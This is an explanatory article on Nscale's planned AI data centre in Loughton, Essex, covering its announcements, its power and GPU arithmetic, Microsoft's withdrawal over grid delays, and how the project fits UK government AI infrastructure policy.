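# Nscale's Loughton data centre and the UK's AI infrastructure plans

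## The site, the company and what was announced

Nscale's Loughton data centre is a planned large AI computing site in Loughton, Essex, just north-east of London. The British company Nscale announced it in January 2025. In September 2025, Nscale and Microsoft said it would house the UK's largest AI supercomputer, with Microsoft as the main customer. By October 2026, the authorities had told Nscale to expect no power supply until the 2030s, and that month the Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out, as Dina recounted in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO* (2026).

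Ministers had held Nscale up as a British success, so the trouble at Loughton matters for the country's wider AI infrastructure plans. Critics say Nscale and the government announced a computer long before the project had much substance. Nscale blames the problems on a shortage of grid capacity across London.

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. An AI data centre does most of its computing on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel and that developers use to train and run AI models. The GPUs in the Loughton plans come from the American company Nvidia. GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin are successive generations of its hardware.

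The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW), a unit of power. The figure can refer to the load of the computers or to the most that the site may draw from the grid, which has to be larger because cooling also needs electricity. For Loughton, 90MW has been used in both senses. Nscale has spoken of 50MW of AI capacity that could grow to 90MW, while Pratty (2026) wrote of a 90MW grid connection in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*. If the site never gets more power than that connection supplies, its computers could not use the full 90MW.

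Nscale is what the press calls a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. A neocloud finds land and power, buys the chips, often with borrowed money, and signs up customers years ahead. Some of those customers are bigger cloud companies, such as Microsoft, which meant to use Loughton for its Azure cloud service. According to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*, Nscale had about 25,000 chips running in August 2026 and nearly 289,000 running or under contract. The first batch for Loughton, 23,040 GPUs, would have nearly doubled the number running.

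### A scaffolding yard on Langston Road

The site is on an industrial estate on Langston Road, near Debden station and the Bank of England's printing works. It was the yard of a local firm, Alandale Scaffolding, and planning papers still use that firm's name as the address. The minutes in Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee 16 March 2026* (2026) show that councillors discussed the data centre at the same meeting as illuminated signs for a Travelodge and a BMW dealership, also on Langston Road.

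Plans for a data centre on this land are much older than Nscale. In *Plans For a Three-story Data Facility in Loughton, Northeast London*, Oladimeji (2023) traced them to a 2007 proposal for two data facilities, probably on the same plot. The approval for those lapsed in 2011. Permission for a 140,000-square-foot data centre was granted in 2013 and again in 2019, but the land was still a scaffolding yard in February 2023.

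By then Alandale had applied to build a larger, three-storey building of 185,150 square feet (about 17,200 square metres), with offices, rooftop plant and an electrical substation. It named no future user and gave no figure for power capacity. In its application, Alandale recommended the location for its security, fibre connections and power, which became the obstacle about three years later. It thought the site would suit companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

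The site received outline permission in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. Outline permission approves a building in principle and leaves the details for later. So the site was a working yard with outline permission when Nscale took it up, and the yard was still in use in spring 2026.

### From bitcoin mining to AI

Nscale was a very young company, registered at Companies House, the UK register of companies, on 29 May 2024. It grew out of Arkon Energy, a Melbourne cryptocurrency-mining business that Josh Payne, now Nscale's chief executive, had founded with Nathan Townsend. Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* gives the fullest account of this change.

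Arkon supplied data centres for cryptocurrency mining, in which specialised computers run continuous calculations to earn new coins, and had sites in Ohio and Norway. Like AI computing, mining depends on large amounts of cheap electricity and on buildings that can power and cool dense racks of chips. In December 2023 Payne announced that Arkon had secured $110m, which he called the largest private funding round for a bitcoin-mining platform that year. Most of the planned growth was in America, where Arkon meant to triple its capacity to 300MW, but Payne also planned to start an AI cloud service from the existing Norwegian data centre.

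In February 2024 Arkon began trying to list on the Amsterdam stock exchange through a reverse merger, in which a private company combines with a shell company and takes over its listing. The two sides ended their talks in November 2024. Arkon had spun out Nscale in the meantime. Nscale bought Kontena, a maker of modular (prefabricated) data centres, in July 2024 and raised $155m that December. Computer Weekly understood that it had also raised about $30m in seed money a year earlier.

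Nscale's main working asset at this stage was a hydroelectric-powered data centre at Glomfjord in Norway. Nscale described it as a 60MW site in January 2025, but in March 2026 Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* listed 30MW there, with 60MW planned. Capacity figures in this business often include what a company intends to build, and the Loughton figures may do the same.

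Of the seven Nscale directors Computer Weekly found on the register, four lived in the United States, two in the UK and one in Australia. The company had its headquarters in London and confirmed in September 2025 that it was opening an office in Mayfair.

### Two announcements, eight months apart

Nscale (2025) announced on 13 January that it would invest $2.5bn in the UK's data centre industry over three years. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan the same day, and Nscale presented the investment as support for that plan. Nscale planned to build both fixed and modular data centres, with work on several modular sites starting in the second half of 2025.

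Loughton was the only location named. Nscale said it had confirmed its first UK data centre with the "purchase" of a site there. It said the site "is equipped to support 50MW" of AI and high-performance computing, with room to raise the power allocation to 90MW, although the site was then a scaffolding yard. The building would use liquid cooling and could house up to 45,000 GB200 GPUs. Nscale expected the project to create 500 jobs during construction and another 250 operating jobs over three years. It scheduled the site to go live in the fourth quarter of 2026. It named no customers, referring only generally to industry, research institutions and businesses that wanted to keep their data in the UK.

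In the second announcement, on the evening of 16 September, Nscale (2025) named Microsoft as the customer. It said the two companies had "entered a commitment" on the Loughton campus, which would be the UK's largest AI supercomputer once it went live. The site would start with 23,040 GB300 GPUs, delivered in the first quarter of 2027.

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 45,000 GB200 GPUs | 23,040 GB300 GPUs initially |
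| Megawatts | 50MW, scalable to 90MW | 50MW, scalable to 90MW |
| Date | Site live in Q4 2026 | Chips delivered in Q1 2027 |
| Customer | None named | Microsoft |

Loughton was part of a larger package of "up to 58,640" GPUs across the UK, announced that evening. The total comprised 23,040 for Loughton, 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia, and up to 31,000 for Stargate UK, a separate plan by OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to place AI chips at several British sites. OpenAI had committed only to "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and possibly more later. Loughton therefore made up about two-fifths of the advertised total, and a considerably larger share of any firm commitments.

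Nscale's January figure of 45,000 chips for Loughton was a ceiling and its September figure of 23,040 was a first instalment, so the project was probably not halved. The power figures also suggest that the two numbers describe different stages of the same site. If 50MW serves 23,040 GPUs, each has about 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate 90MW would serve about 41,500 GPUs, which is not far from the January ceiling, whereas 45,000 GPUs on 50MW would have only 1.1 kilowatts each. This is an inference, because Nscale never said which power level the 45,000 belonged to, and the two chip generations differ. Still, Nscale could name a customer for about half of the chips it had first advertised.

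The dates are harder to reconcile, partly because they mark different things. In January Nscale said when the site would be live, but in September it gave only a delivery date for the chips. Engineers have to install and test chips before a site can open, so the new wording implied an opening in early 2027 at the soonest. Nscale did not explain the change at the time.

Nscale explained the delay in March 2026, telling the Telegraph that it had recently updated the schedule to accommodate "the latest Vera Rubin 200 technology". It now expected construction to begin in the second quarter of 2026 and the site to operate from the second quarter of 2027, as Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears* reported. Data Centre Review also reported that Nscale attributed the delay to technology upgrades, not planning. This amounted to a third version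 of the plan, again with newer chips, though Nscale's statement did not specify how many.

By September 2025 the date had already moved into 2027, and Nscale was still promising GB300 chips, so the switch to Vera Rubin cannot easily explain that delay. It could explain the further slip from the first quarter to the second.

Even the revised schedule was tight, with about a year for building. Computer Weekly reported that a fixed data centre usually takes 24 to 36 months to build, while modular units can be delivered in a matter of months, and described Loughton as a mixture of both. A year was conceivable for the modular part but optimistic for the rest. The same article gave 23,000 GB300s and an opening in late 2026, combining the chips from Nscale's September announcement with the date from its January one. Neither announcement contains both details.

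### What the £2bn was for

The sum most often attached to the project is £2bn, and sources use it for two different things.

In Nscale's January 2025 announcement, the $2.5bn is the total for the national programme. Nscale promised £2 billion for "the UK data centre industry" in the heading and $2.5bn over three years in the text, roughly the same amount at the exchange rate of the time. The money was to cover the modular sites and later fixed ones as well as Loughton. Both Computer Weekly articles also treat the figure as the national total, and the later one describes it as investment in UK data centres up to 2028.

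Reports from the summer of 2026 onwards use the £2bn figure for Loughton alone. In July, Pratty wrote of a flagship data centre "estimated to cost £2bn". In August, Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* referred to the "planned £2 billion Loughton facility". In October, Ingham (2026) was headlined *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*.

Pratty did not say whose estimate it was. It could be a new costing, since Nscale had by then enlarged the building and chosen newer chips, or it could be the old figure for the national programme, applied to its best-known site. The second seems likelier because the sum is identical and comes with no breakdown, but the reporting does not confirm either. It is safer to treat £2bn as the size of the national programme, of which Loughton was the first part, and the cost of Loughton itself as uncertain.

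On either reading, Nscale did not yet have the money when it made the pledge. It had raised around $185m by January 2025, less than a tenth of what it promised to invest, so most of the rest would have to come from new investors, lenders or customers. Nscale (2025) announced a further $1.1bn on 25 September, nine days after the news about Microsoft, in a round led by the Norwegian industrial investor Aker. It raised another $2bn in March 2026, bringing the total to just over $4.9bn by Computer Weekly's count. That money also had to fund Nscale's projects abroad, and Eastern Eye reported that the March round was for growth in America.

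### Timeline to October 2026

- February 2023: The trade press reports Alandale Scaffolding's application for a data centre on Langston Road.
- 29 May 2024: Nscale joins the UK register of companies.
- 2024: The Loughton data centre receives outline planning permission.
- December 2024: Nscale raises $155m.
- 13 January 2025: Nscale announces $2.5bn for UK data centres and names Loughton as its first site.
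- 16 September 2025: Nscale and Microsoft announce their commitment for 23,040 GPUs at Loughton.
- 25 September 2025: Nscale announces that it has raised $1.1bn.
- March 2026: Nscale raises $2bn at a valuation of $14.6bn, and gives the second quarter of 2027 as the new date for Loughton.
- 16 March 2026: Loughton Town Council objects to a larger design for the building.
- 13 July 2026: Pratty reports that grid power will not be ready for the planned 2027 opening.
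- 20 July 2026: Town councillors note a petition of over 2,000 signatures and the approval of the changed design, according to Loughton Town Council's *Planning and Licensing Committee 20 July 2026* (2026).
- August 2026: The AI company Anthropic agrees to spend $45bn on Nscale's computing over six years.
- 18 September 2026: Nscale (2026) announces that it has filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.
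- 3 October 2026: Cawley (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay because UK's 'largest AI supercomputer'*, reports that the grid cannot supply enough power.
- 18 October 2026: Dina relays the Telegraph's report that Microsoft has withdrawn from Loughton.

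## The planned computer and Microsoft's part in it

In its September 2025 plan, Nscale promised 23,040 GB300 GPUs and 50MW. Server makers publish how much power these chips need, so anyone can check the plan with simple arithmetic.

Nvidia designed the GB300 for tall cabinets, called racks, that hold 72 GPUs each, so 23,040 GPUs fill 320 racks. The American server maker Supermicro (2026) builds each rack from 18 trays, each with four GPUs and two ordinary processors. Nine more trays hold switches that link all 72 GPUs closely enough to work as a single computer. Liquid cools the chips.

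Each rack weighs about 1.5 tonnes and takes up two-thirds of a square metre. All 320 would cover about 205 square metres, or 1.2% of the 17,200-square-metre building that Alandale Scaffolding had proposed. Aisles, cooling plant and electrical equipment need far more room than the computers, but power was always likely to limit the Loughton site before floor space did.

The figure of 23,040 GPUs also suggests that it came from a specific machine design. HPE, another server maker, allows at most eight of these racks on one cooling unit, and Nvidia plans its installations in groups of eight. Loughton's 320 racks make exactly 40 such groups. The January 2025 ceiling of 45,000 GB200 GPUs would fill 625 racks, which do not divide evenly into groups of eight.

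### Whether 50MW was enough

Supermicro puts the operating power of a GB300 rack at 132 to 140kW, so 320 racks would draw 42 to 45MW. HPE lists a normal load of 132kW and a peak of about 155kW, so the total would be just under 50MW if every rack peaked at once. HPE also advises customers to size the power rails above the racks for 192kW each, but that figure is a margin for the building's internal wiring, not an estimate of the site's demand on the grid.

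These totals exclude the building's cooling plant and the storage and networking equipment outside the racks. Nscale gave no figure for this overhead in its announcements. The site would need 46 to 49MW if the overhead added 10%, or 51 to 54MW if it added 20%.

The planned 50MW is about right for 23,040 GPUs, but Nscale did not define "50MW of AI capacity". If the figure covers only the computing load, the racks would leave 5 to 8MW for storage and networking, and the site would draw more than 50MW from the grid. If it covers the whole site, overhead would have to stay below 12 to 18%, which is demanding.

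Nscale's larger project for Microsoft in Texas provides a cross-check on Loughton's power needs. Nscale (2025) planned about 104,000 GB300 GPUs there on a campus of roughly 240MW, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU. At the same rate, Loughton would need 53MW. Loughton should need somewhat less power for cooling, because Essex is cooler than west Texas.

The same method shows how much power the January plan's 45,000 chips needed. Supermicro lists 125 to 135 kilowatts for a rack of the older GB200 chips. Nvidia tells designers to allow 1.2 megawatts for eight racks, or 150 kilowatts each. Its figure is higher probably because it includes some supporting equipment.

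| | 320 GB300 racks (September 2025) | 625 GB200 racks (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 23,040 | 45,000 |
| At Supermicro's operating power | 42–45MW | 78–84MW |
| At Nvidia's allowance for GB200 racks | 48MW | 94MW |

The 45,000 GPUs could not have run on 50MW, so they needed the 90MW version of the site. If 90MW was the size of the grid connection, as Pratty reported, the site could have run all 45,000 only if overhead used very little power.

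Nobody outside the company can repeat the exercise for the later Vera Rubin version, because Nscale gave no number of chips for it.

### "The UK's largest AI supercomputer"

Nscale said Loughton would be the UK's largest AI supercomputer when it went live. It would easily have been larger than the public machines of the time. Isambard-AI, the national AI research computer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, and Dawn in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Loughton would have had more than four times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI, and each would have been newer and faster at AI work.

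In the same announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, left out the word "AI" and called it "the UK's largest supercomputer", which is harder to defend. Scientists usually rank supercomputers by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, which weather models and physics simulations need. AI can use much lower precision, and Nvidia gave up most of the GB300's high-precision speed to make it faster at low-precision arithmetic. Isambard-AI would probably be faster on the traditional measure.

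The claim also concerned 2027, so Loughton has to be compared with whatever else would be running in Britain by then. According to the news site Parameter, Nvidia expected to sell 120,000 GPUs into the UK as part of an £11bn investment. Loughton accounted for about a fifth of those. Stargate UK might eventually have had more GPUs than Loughton's first stage, but they would have been spread over several sites. If Loughton opened on time, it had a good chance of being the largest single installation at first, though it is unclear how long it would have remained so.

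Whether 320 racks make one computer depends on how the owner connects and uses them. Microsoft wanted Loughton for Azure, which rents computing to many customers at once. It could have joined the racks for one large job or divided them among thousands of small ones. Either way, it would have been a commercial machine, and British researchers would have had to rent time on it like any other customer. Lockwood, who keeps a public list of Microsoft's supercomputers, listed Loughton as a single cluster for 2027 and later marked it as cancelled.

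Loughton was modest by international standards. The Texas project has four and a half times as many GPUs. The Next Web reported that Microsoft added a gigawatt of data centre capacity in the March quarter alone. That is twenty times the capacity of Loughton's first stage. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* describes a letter of intent between Nscale and Microsoft for up to 1.35 gigawatts at one campus. The label "largest in the UK" reflected how little AI computing Britain had as much as the size of the project.

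### What an anchor customer does

DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* calls Microsoft the site's would-be "anchor tenant". The term comes from shopping centres, where the first to sign is a department store whose presence makes the rest of the building easier to finance and let. At a data centre, the anchor tenant may take the whole building.

A neocloud has to spend heavily before it earns anything, so it first finds a large, creditworthy customer that promises to rent the capacity for several years. It uses that promise to borrow money for the chips from lenders, who are in effect relying more on the customer's ability to pay than on the neocloud's. The neocloud then repays the loan from the rent.

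In return, the builder commits to a deadline. The customer normally starts paying only when it receives working capacity, and such contracts usually let the customer withdraw if the capacity arrives too late. Until it delivers, the builder bears the cost of any delay, including delays it did not cause.

Nscale already has a landlord, a customer and lenders for its Texas project. TheEnergyMag's *Nscale Wins $14B Microsoft AI Deal* (2025) reported that Nscale rents the site from a company called Ionic Digital for ten years and takes its full 234MW. Microsoft rents the computing from Nscale. On 31 August 2026, more than ten months after the Microsoft deal, Nscale secured about $3bn of loan commitments for GPUs in Texas and at a second project in North Carolina. Nscale owes ten years of rent whatever happens, so if Microsoft's contract there is shorter, Nscale will have to find another customer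 for the remaining years.

A data centre builder can sign a customer and still fail to secure financing. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, found in Nscale's S-1 that its agreements with the AI company Anthropic, worth up to $44.6bn, still had no committed financing. Losing an anchor customer is more certain to harm the builder, because it then has no promised rent to borrow against.

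Microsoft builds its own data centres on a huge scale, but it rents from Nscale to save time. The Next Web explained that Nscale buys and installs the GPUs and runs the building, which brings capacity online faster than Microsoft could alone, at a time when Azure could not meet demand. A late site is therefore worth much less to Microsoft, even if it otherwise matches the order.

### What Microsoft had promised

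Little information about Loughton is public. The companies said they had "entered a commitment" and described the computer, but did not give the price, the length of the contract or the terms on which either side could leave. They also did not say whether Microsoft's commitment depended on the site getting its power.

Microsoft's deal for Narvik, in northern Norway, came with much more detail than the plan for Loughton. Modern Power Systems described the deal, made with a joint venture between Nscale and Aker, as a binding five-year agreement worth about $6.2bn, at a site with "secured grid capacity". Nobody used the word "binding" or mentioned secured grid capacity for Loughton.

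Nscale also softened its own language. Nine days after announcing the commitment, it wrote in the news release about its $1.1bn fundraising that it and Microsoft had announced "plans to develop" the supercomputer. It presented the fundraising as following its recent deals, prominently including Microsoft's, so Loughton was already helping its case with investors. In October 2025, Nscale again referred to Loughton as "plans".

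Microsoft and Nscale probably had some kind of contract by 2026. *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, says Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity at Loughton. Aker's chief executive later called the lost deal a "minor contract", according to Tech.eu's *Microsoft "minor contract" loss, says Nscale key investor* (2026). It is less clear whether the two companies had signed the contract when they made the announcement in September 2025 or had only agreed to negotiate one.

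Another reason to read Nscale's announcements closely is that one of them misstated how much Microsoft had agreed to, though in Texas rather than at Loughton. Nscale's October 2025 release originally said that Microsoft held an option on a 700MW second phase in Texas, and National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips* repeated this as fact. Nscale withdrew the statement on 5 November 2026, more than a year later, while its share sale was pending.

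### Loughton in the 200,000-GPU agreement

That October release announced an "expanded deal" with Microsoft for approximately 200,000 GB300 GPUs, in four countries. Press reports since then have disagreed about whether Loughton was part of it. The release lists four sites:

| Site | GPUs | Planned start | How Nscale described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 | Q3 2026 | New |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Not given | Earlier agreement the deal "builds on" |
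| Loughton | 23,000 | Q1 2027 | Earlier plans the deal "builds on" |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | Q1 2026 | New |
| Total | 191,600 | | |

Without Loughton, the total would be 168,600, well short of 200,000, and would cover three countries instead of four. Nscale therefore counted Loughton in the headline number.

Sources differ on whether Loughton was part of a single contract. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Cuts Fourth Nscale Deal With Texas AI Data Center* (2025) counted Texas as the fourth deal between the companies in two months, which suggests that each of the four sites had its own agreement and that Nscale added them up. Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026) treats Loughton as one part of a single $24bn contract. Bloomberg's account fits later events better, because Microsoft dropped Loughton while the other three projects continued.

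Some outlets valued the October deal at up to $14bn, while Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers* gave up to $24bn. Both figures seem to be estimates based on the Narvik price rather than prices that Microsoft or Nscale disclosed. At Narvik, $6.2bn for 52,000 GPUs works out at about $119,000 per GPU over five years. Multiplying that by the 116,600 GPUs in Texas and Portugal gives $13.9bn, and National Technology News confirms that the Financial Times reached its $14bn by comparing prices per GPU. Multiplying it by 200,000 GPUs gives $23.8bn.

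At the Narvik rate, Loughton would have brought Nscale about $2.7bn over five years. This is the best available estimate of what Microsoft's promise was worth, but it could be very inaccurate. Electricity costs much more in Essex than in northern Norway, so Nscale may have charged more, and the contract may not have run for five years.

### Microsoft's UK pledge

Microsoft made a far larger commitment to the UK in the same week of September 2025, which The Next Web puts at $30bn. Parameter reported $15.5bn of new spending on computing equipment and mentioned Loughton in the next sentence, so readers could easily assume Microsoft was buying the supercomputer with that money.

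Nscale was to buy the chips and rent them to Microsoft. Microsoft may have included the future rent in its $30bn pledge, since companies often count long leases as investment, but this is unclear from the reporting. If it did, Loughton, the most visible part of Microsoft's British plans, would account for an estimated $2.7bn, or about 9%, of the pledge.

The same chips could also appear in other companies' totals. Nscale counted the 23,040 GPUs in its UK commitment, and Nvidia very probably counted them among the 120,000 it expected to sell into the country. Adding up the investments announced that week therefore risks counting Loughton two or three times.

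Nvidia's total allows a rough estimate of what the site would cost to build. Spread over 120,000 GPUs, £11bn comes to about £92,000 each, including a share of the land, power and buildings. At that rate, a site with 23,040 GPUs would cost £2.1bn, close to the £2bn that reporters later gave for Loughton. The match does not show where they got their figure, but it makes £2bn a believable cost for Loughton alone, including the chips. It also means that £2bn could not have paid for both a site of this size and a national programme.

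According to Parameter, about 70% of Nvidia's £11bn was for computing and networking equipment, and the rest was for land, power and buildings. If Loughton's costs were split the same way, roughly £1.5bn would have gone on machines that Nscale could install at any suitable site with enough electricity.

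## The government's case: private data centres as national infrastructure

Ministers had a policy reason to welcome Loughton. On 13 January 2025, the day Nscale announced the site, Keir Starmer's Labour government agreed to carry out all 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Clifford argued that Britain needs far more AI computing on its own soil and that private companies will have to pay for most of it. The government's part is to attract those companies and deal with the planning and power problems that slow them down.

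### Growth, security and a say in AI

Clifford expected the economy to depend much more on computing within ten years. He wanted the "learning by doing" to happen in Britain, so that new industries would start there. *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025), the UK government's press release that day, cited an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by up to 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of up to £47bn a year over a decade. That gain would come from using AI throughout the economy, and British firms could get much of it by renting computers abroad, so the estimate supports adopting AI more than it supports building data centres in Britain.

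The direct gains from the buildings are smaller. In the House of Commons Library's briefing *Data centres*, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) call the number of jobs "relatively modest" for the size and cost of the sites. Their example is a £10bn campus at Blyth in Northumberland, which should employ about 400 people on site. Nscale's promise of 250 operating jobs from a £2bn programme looks high for its cost by comparison.

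The security argument is stronger. If computing runs short worldwide, or another government restricts access to it, a country with its own data centres can fall back on them. Clifford also argued that hosting advanced AI could decide whether Britain helps to shape the technology or others make the decisions "entirely outside our borders". Presumably a company with billions of pounds of equipment in Britain has more reason to listen to British ministers.

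Technology companies can also gain influence over the government. The defence think tank RUSI warned in *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?* that courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them and deepen its dependence on them. Which side gains influence depends largely on which can more easily withdraw. A company that has already installed its machines in Britain cannot leave cheaply, but one that has only promised to rent them can, so Loughton gave ministers little influence over Microsoft before the site opened.

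Clifford admitted that nobody knows how AI will develop and called investment in it an "asymmetric bet". If progress slows, Britain still has useful data centres, but it loses much more if progress continues and it has built none. The bet is especially attractive to a government when private investors put up the money, because they bear most of the loss if demand is lower than expected.

### Why the state would not pay for it

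In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025), DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, three times the capacity of all its data centres at the time. The government committed up to £2bn by 2030, all for public computing. More than £1bn of that would expand the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations per second.) Up to £750m would pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

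A 50MW site like Loughton would cost about £2.1bn with its chips, as estimated above from Nvidia's figures. The whole public budget would have paid for roughly one such site. At the same rate, the additional 4GW would cost nearly £170bn. This is a crude estimate, since many AI-capable buildings will hold cheaper equipment, but even a quarter of that sum would be about twenty times the public budget. Clifford had described Britain as a medium-sized country with "a tight fiscal situation", and ministers accepted that private companies would supply the "vast majority" of computing.

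Supporters of the policy have doubted that private builders will move fast enough. The Tony Blair Institute agreed in *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* that Britain must build, but thought the country unlikely to reach 6GW at the existing pace. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* projected 4.9GW by 2030.

### What the government offers builders

The government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, four months before Nscale announced its Loughton data centre. According to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024), the status gives operators a dedicated government team, priority access to the security services and coordinated help in an emergency such as a cyber attack. It does not provide the money, planning permission or electricity that an unbuilt data centre needs.

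Planning reform is more useful to a developer. Clark and colleagues explain that councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres. techUK's *Government Statement published on Recognising Data Centres as Nationally Significant Infrastructure* describes how ministers also moved in October 2025 to let developers ask for a national decision instead of a local one. Loughton gained little from either reform, because the site had outline permission before Nscale announced the project and later design changes went through the local system.

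The government gives the most help to AI Growth Zones, areas it selects for very large data centres. Clifford proposed them, and ministers named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. Under the *UK Compute Roadmap*, each zone should be able to serve at least 500MW of demand by 2030, and at least one should grow beyond 1GW.

DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, published in November 2025, then set out the detailed rules. It identified slow grid connections as the "single biggest blocker" and proposed ways to speed them up. Officials would remove speculative projects from the connection queue and give the freed capacity first to growth zones and other strategically important projects. They could also reserve capacity at a particular connection point. Every data centre project in a zone would get extra engineering support, and developers might be allowed to build their own high-voltage lines and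 substations. DSIT estimated that the package could cut the wait for power by up to five years and attract up to £100bn of additional investment.

From April 2027, electricity would also be cheaper in some zones, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. Scottish wind farms sometimes generate more power than the network can carry south, which adds costs to the electricity system. A data centre nearby can reduce those costs by using the surplus, so DSIT proposed to pass part of the saving on to the data centre. A 500MW site could save up to £80m a year. The department offered nothing comparable in the south-east of England, where a new data centre does not relieve this bottleneck.

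Direct public spending on the zones is small. DSIT set aside up to £5m for each, to help local people and businesses adopt AI. English councils can keep all the growth in business rates from their zones for 25 years. Two public finance bodies, the National Wealth Fund and UK Export Finance, may help finance data centres inside the zones.

### Loughton's place in the plans

Ministers mentioned Loughton at two of their largest AI announcements, but they did not build any of their infrastructure policy around it.

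| Date | Plan or announcement | Main figures | Mention of Loughton |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI Opportunities Action Plan | Public AI computing to grow at least 20-fold by 2030 | In the press release, but not in the infrastructure recommendations |
| July 2025 | UK Compute Roadmap | 6GW by 2030; up to £2bn of public money | None |
| September 2025 | US-UK technology agreement | £31bn of investment; 120,000 GPUs | In the press release |
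| November 2025 | AI Growth Zone rules | Zones to get power up to five years sooner | None |
| January 2026 | One-year progress report | Five zones; £28.2bn of investment; over 15,000 jobs | None in the infrastructure section |

In its January 2025 press release, the government credited three companies with £14bn of investment and 13,250 jobs. Vantage Data Centres accounted for £12bn and Nscale for the other £2bn, while Kyndryl promised jobs but no stated sum. The jobs total equals Nscale's 500 construction and 250 operating jobs plus the other two companies' figures, so the government appears to have added up the companies' own promises. It also said that Nscale had signed a contract to build at Loughton by 2026, which critics later disputed.

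In September 2025 the government announced the Tech Prosperity Deal, an agreement with the United States on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described the text as "a series of aspirations". The investments announced alongside it were separate commitments by companies. Ministers said in *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* that Nvidia and its partners would install 120,000 GPUs in Britain, up to 60,000 of them through Nscale. Nscale's own figure, before rounding, was 58,640. Ministers named Loughton as the site of Nscale's supercomputer with Microsoft, and expected a new growth zone in the North East to host part of Stargate UK.

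Ministers put the total investment at more than £31bn. The sums they listed for individual companies add up to about that, with £22bn from Microsoft, £5bn from Google and smaller amounts from five others. They gave no separate sum for Nscale, so if the £31bn included any money for Loughton, it was probably part of Microsoft's share. Microsoft (2025) wrote that its investment would "enable us to build" the supercomputer with Nscale, which supports this reading.

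Loughton was never in an AI Growth Zone. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* infographic (2026) lists the five zones as Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, and Clark and colleagues still counted five in November 2026. The site was also much too small to be a zone itself. Its full 90MW would have been less than a fifth of the 500MW expected of a zone, and 1.5% of the 6GW national target.

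Loughton's location did not suit the policy either. DSIT wanted growth zones to relieve "congested grids" by moving demand to places with more power, whereas Nscale had chosen a site on the edge of London. Building near London has a commercial rationale, since companies that run AI services can benefit from being close to their users. But because Loughton was outside a growth zone, it had no automatic claim to priority in the connection queue. Ministers could have helped it as a project of "strategic" importance, but their published plans do not indicate that they did.

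There is also no sign that Loughton received public money. Both government press releases described it as private investment, and the co-financing the government offered in November 2025 was for growth zones. Building Engineer's *The scale of the issue* reported that the government had "stopped short of providing direct financial assistance" for data centres. Ministers cited Loughton as evidence that their policy was working. They took little financial risk on it, but they also had no investment or purchase agreement that would let them insist that Nscale deliver.

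### Whether Loughton was "sovereign"

In January 2025 the government called Loughton "the largest UK sovereign AI data centre". Nscale likewise promised "UK sovereign, secure and private" computing that would keep customers' data within Europe, according to Electronic Specifier's *Nscale to invest £2 billion in the UK data centre industry*.

Clifford had defined "sovereign" differently in the plan the government adopted that day. He reserved it for computing that the public sector owns or allocates, which lets the state direct it quickly to national priorities. He used "domestic" for computing in Britain that private companies own and operate, which included Loughton. Ministers kept this distinction in the government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, describing public "sovereign compute" as a complement to £25bn of private data centre investment.

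DSIT loosened the definition six months later in the *UK Compute Roadmap*, which defined sovereignty as the ability to act independently where it matters most, not as "isolation or self-sufficiency". In practice, the department wanted computing that was physically in the UK and "strategically aligned with our national goals". Privately owned computing could meet this definition, but the department was writing about growth zones and the AI Research Resource, and Loughton belonged to neither.

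A supporter of the wider definition can point out that Loughton would have been on British soil, under British law and run by a London-based company. A foreign government might stop the export of new chips but could not easily remove those already in Essex. If the American customer left, the British operator could offer the machines to someone else.

Supporters also have a good answer to the objection that the chips were American. Isambard-AI and Dawn also run on American chips, yet both are public machines that meet Clifford's strict definition. If such chips ruled out sovereignty, Britain would have almost no sovereign AI computing. Loughton would still depend on American suppliers for replacement chips, but so would the public supercomputers.

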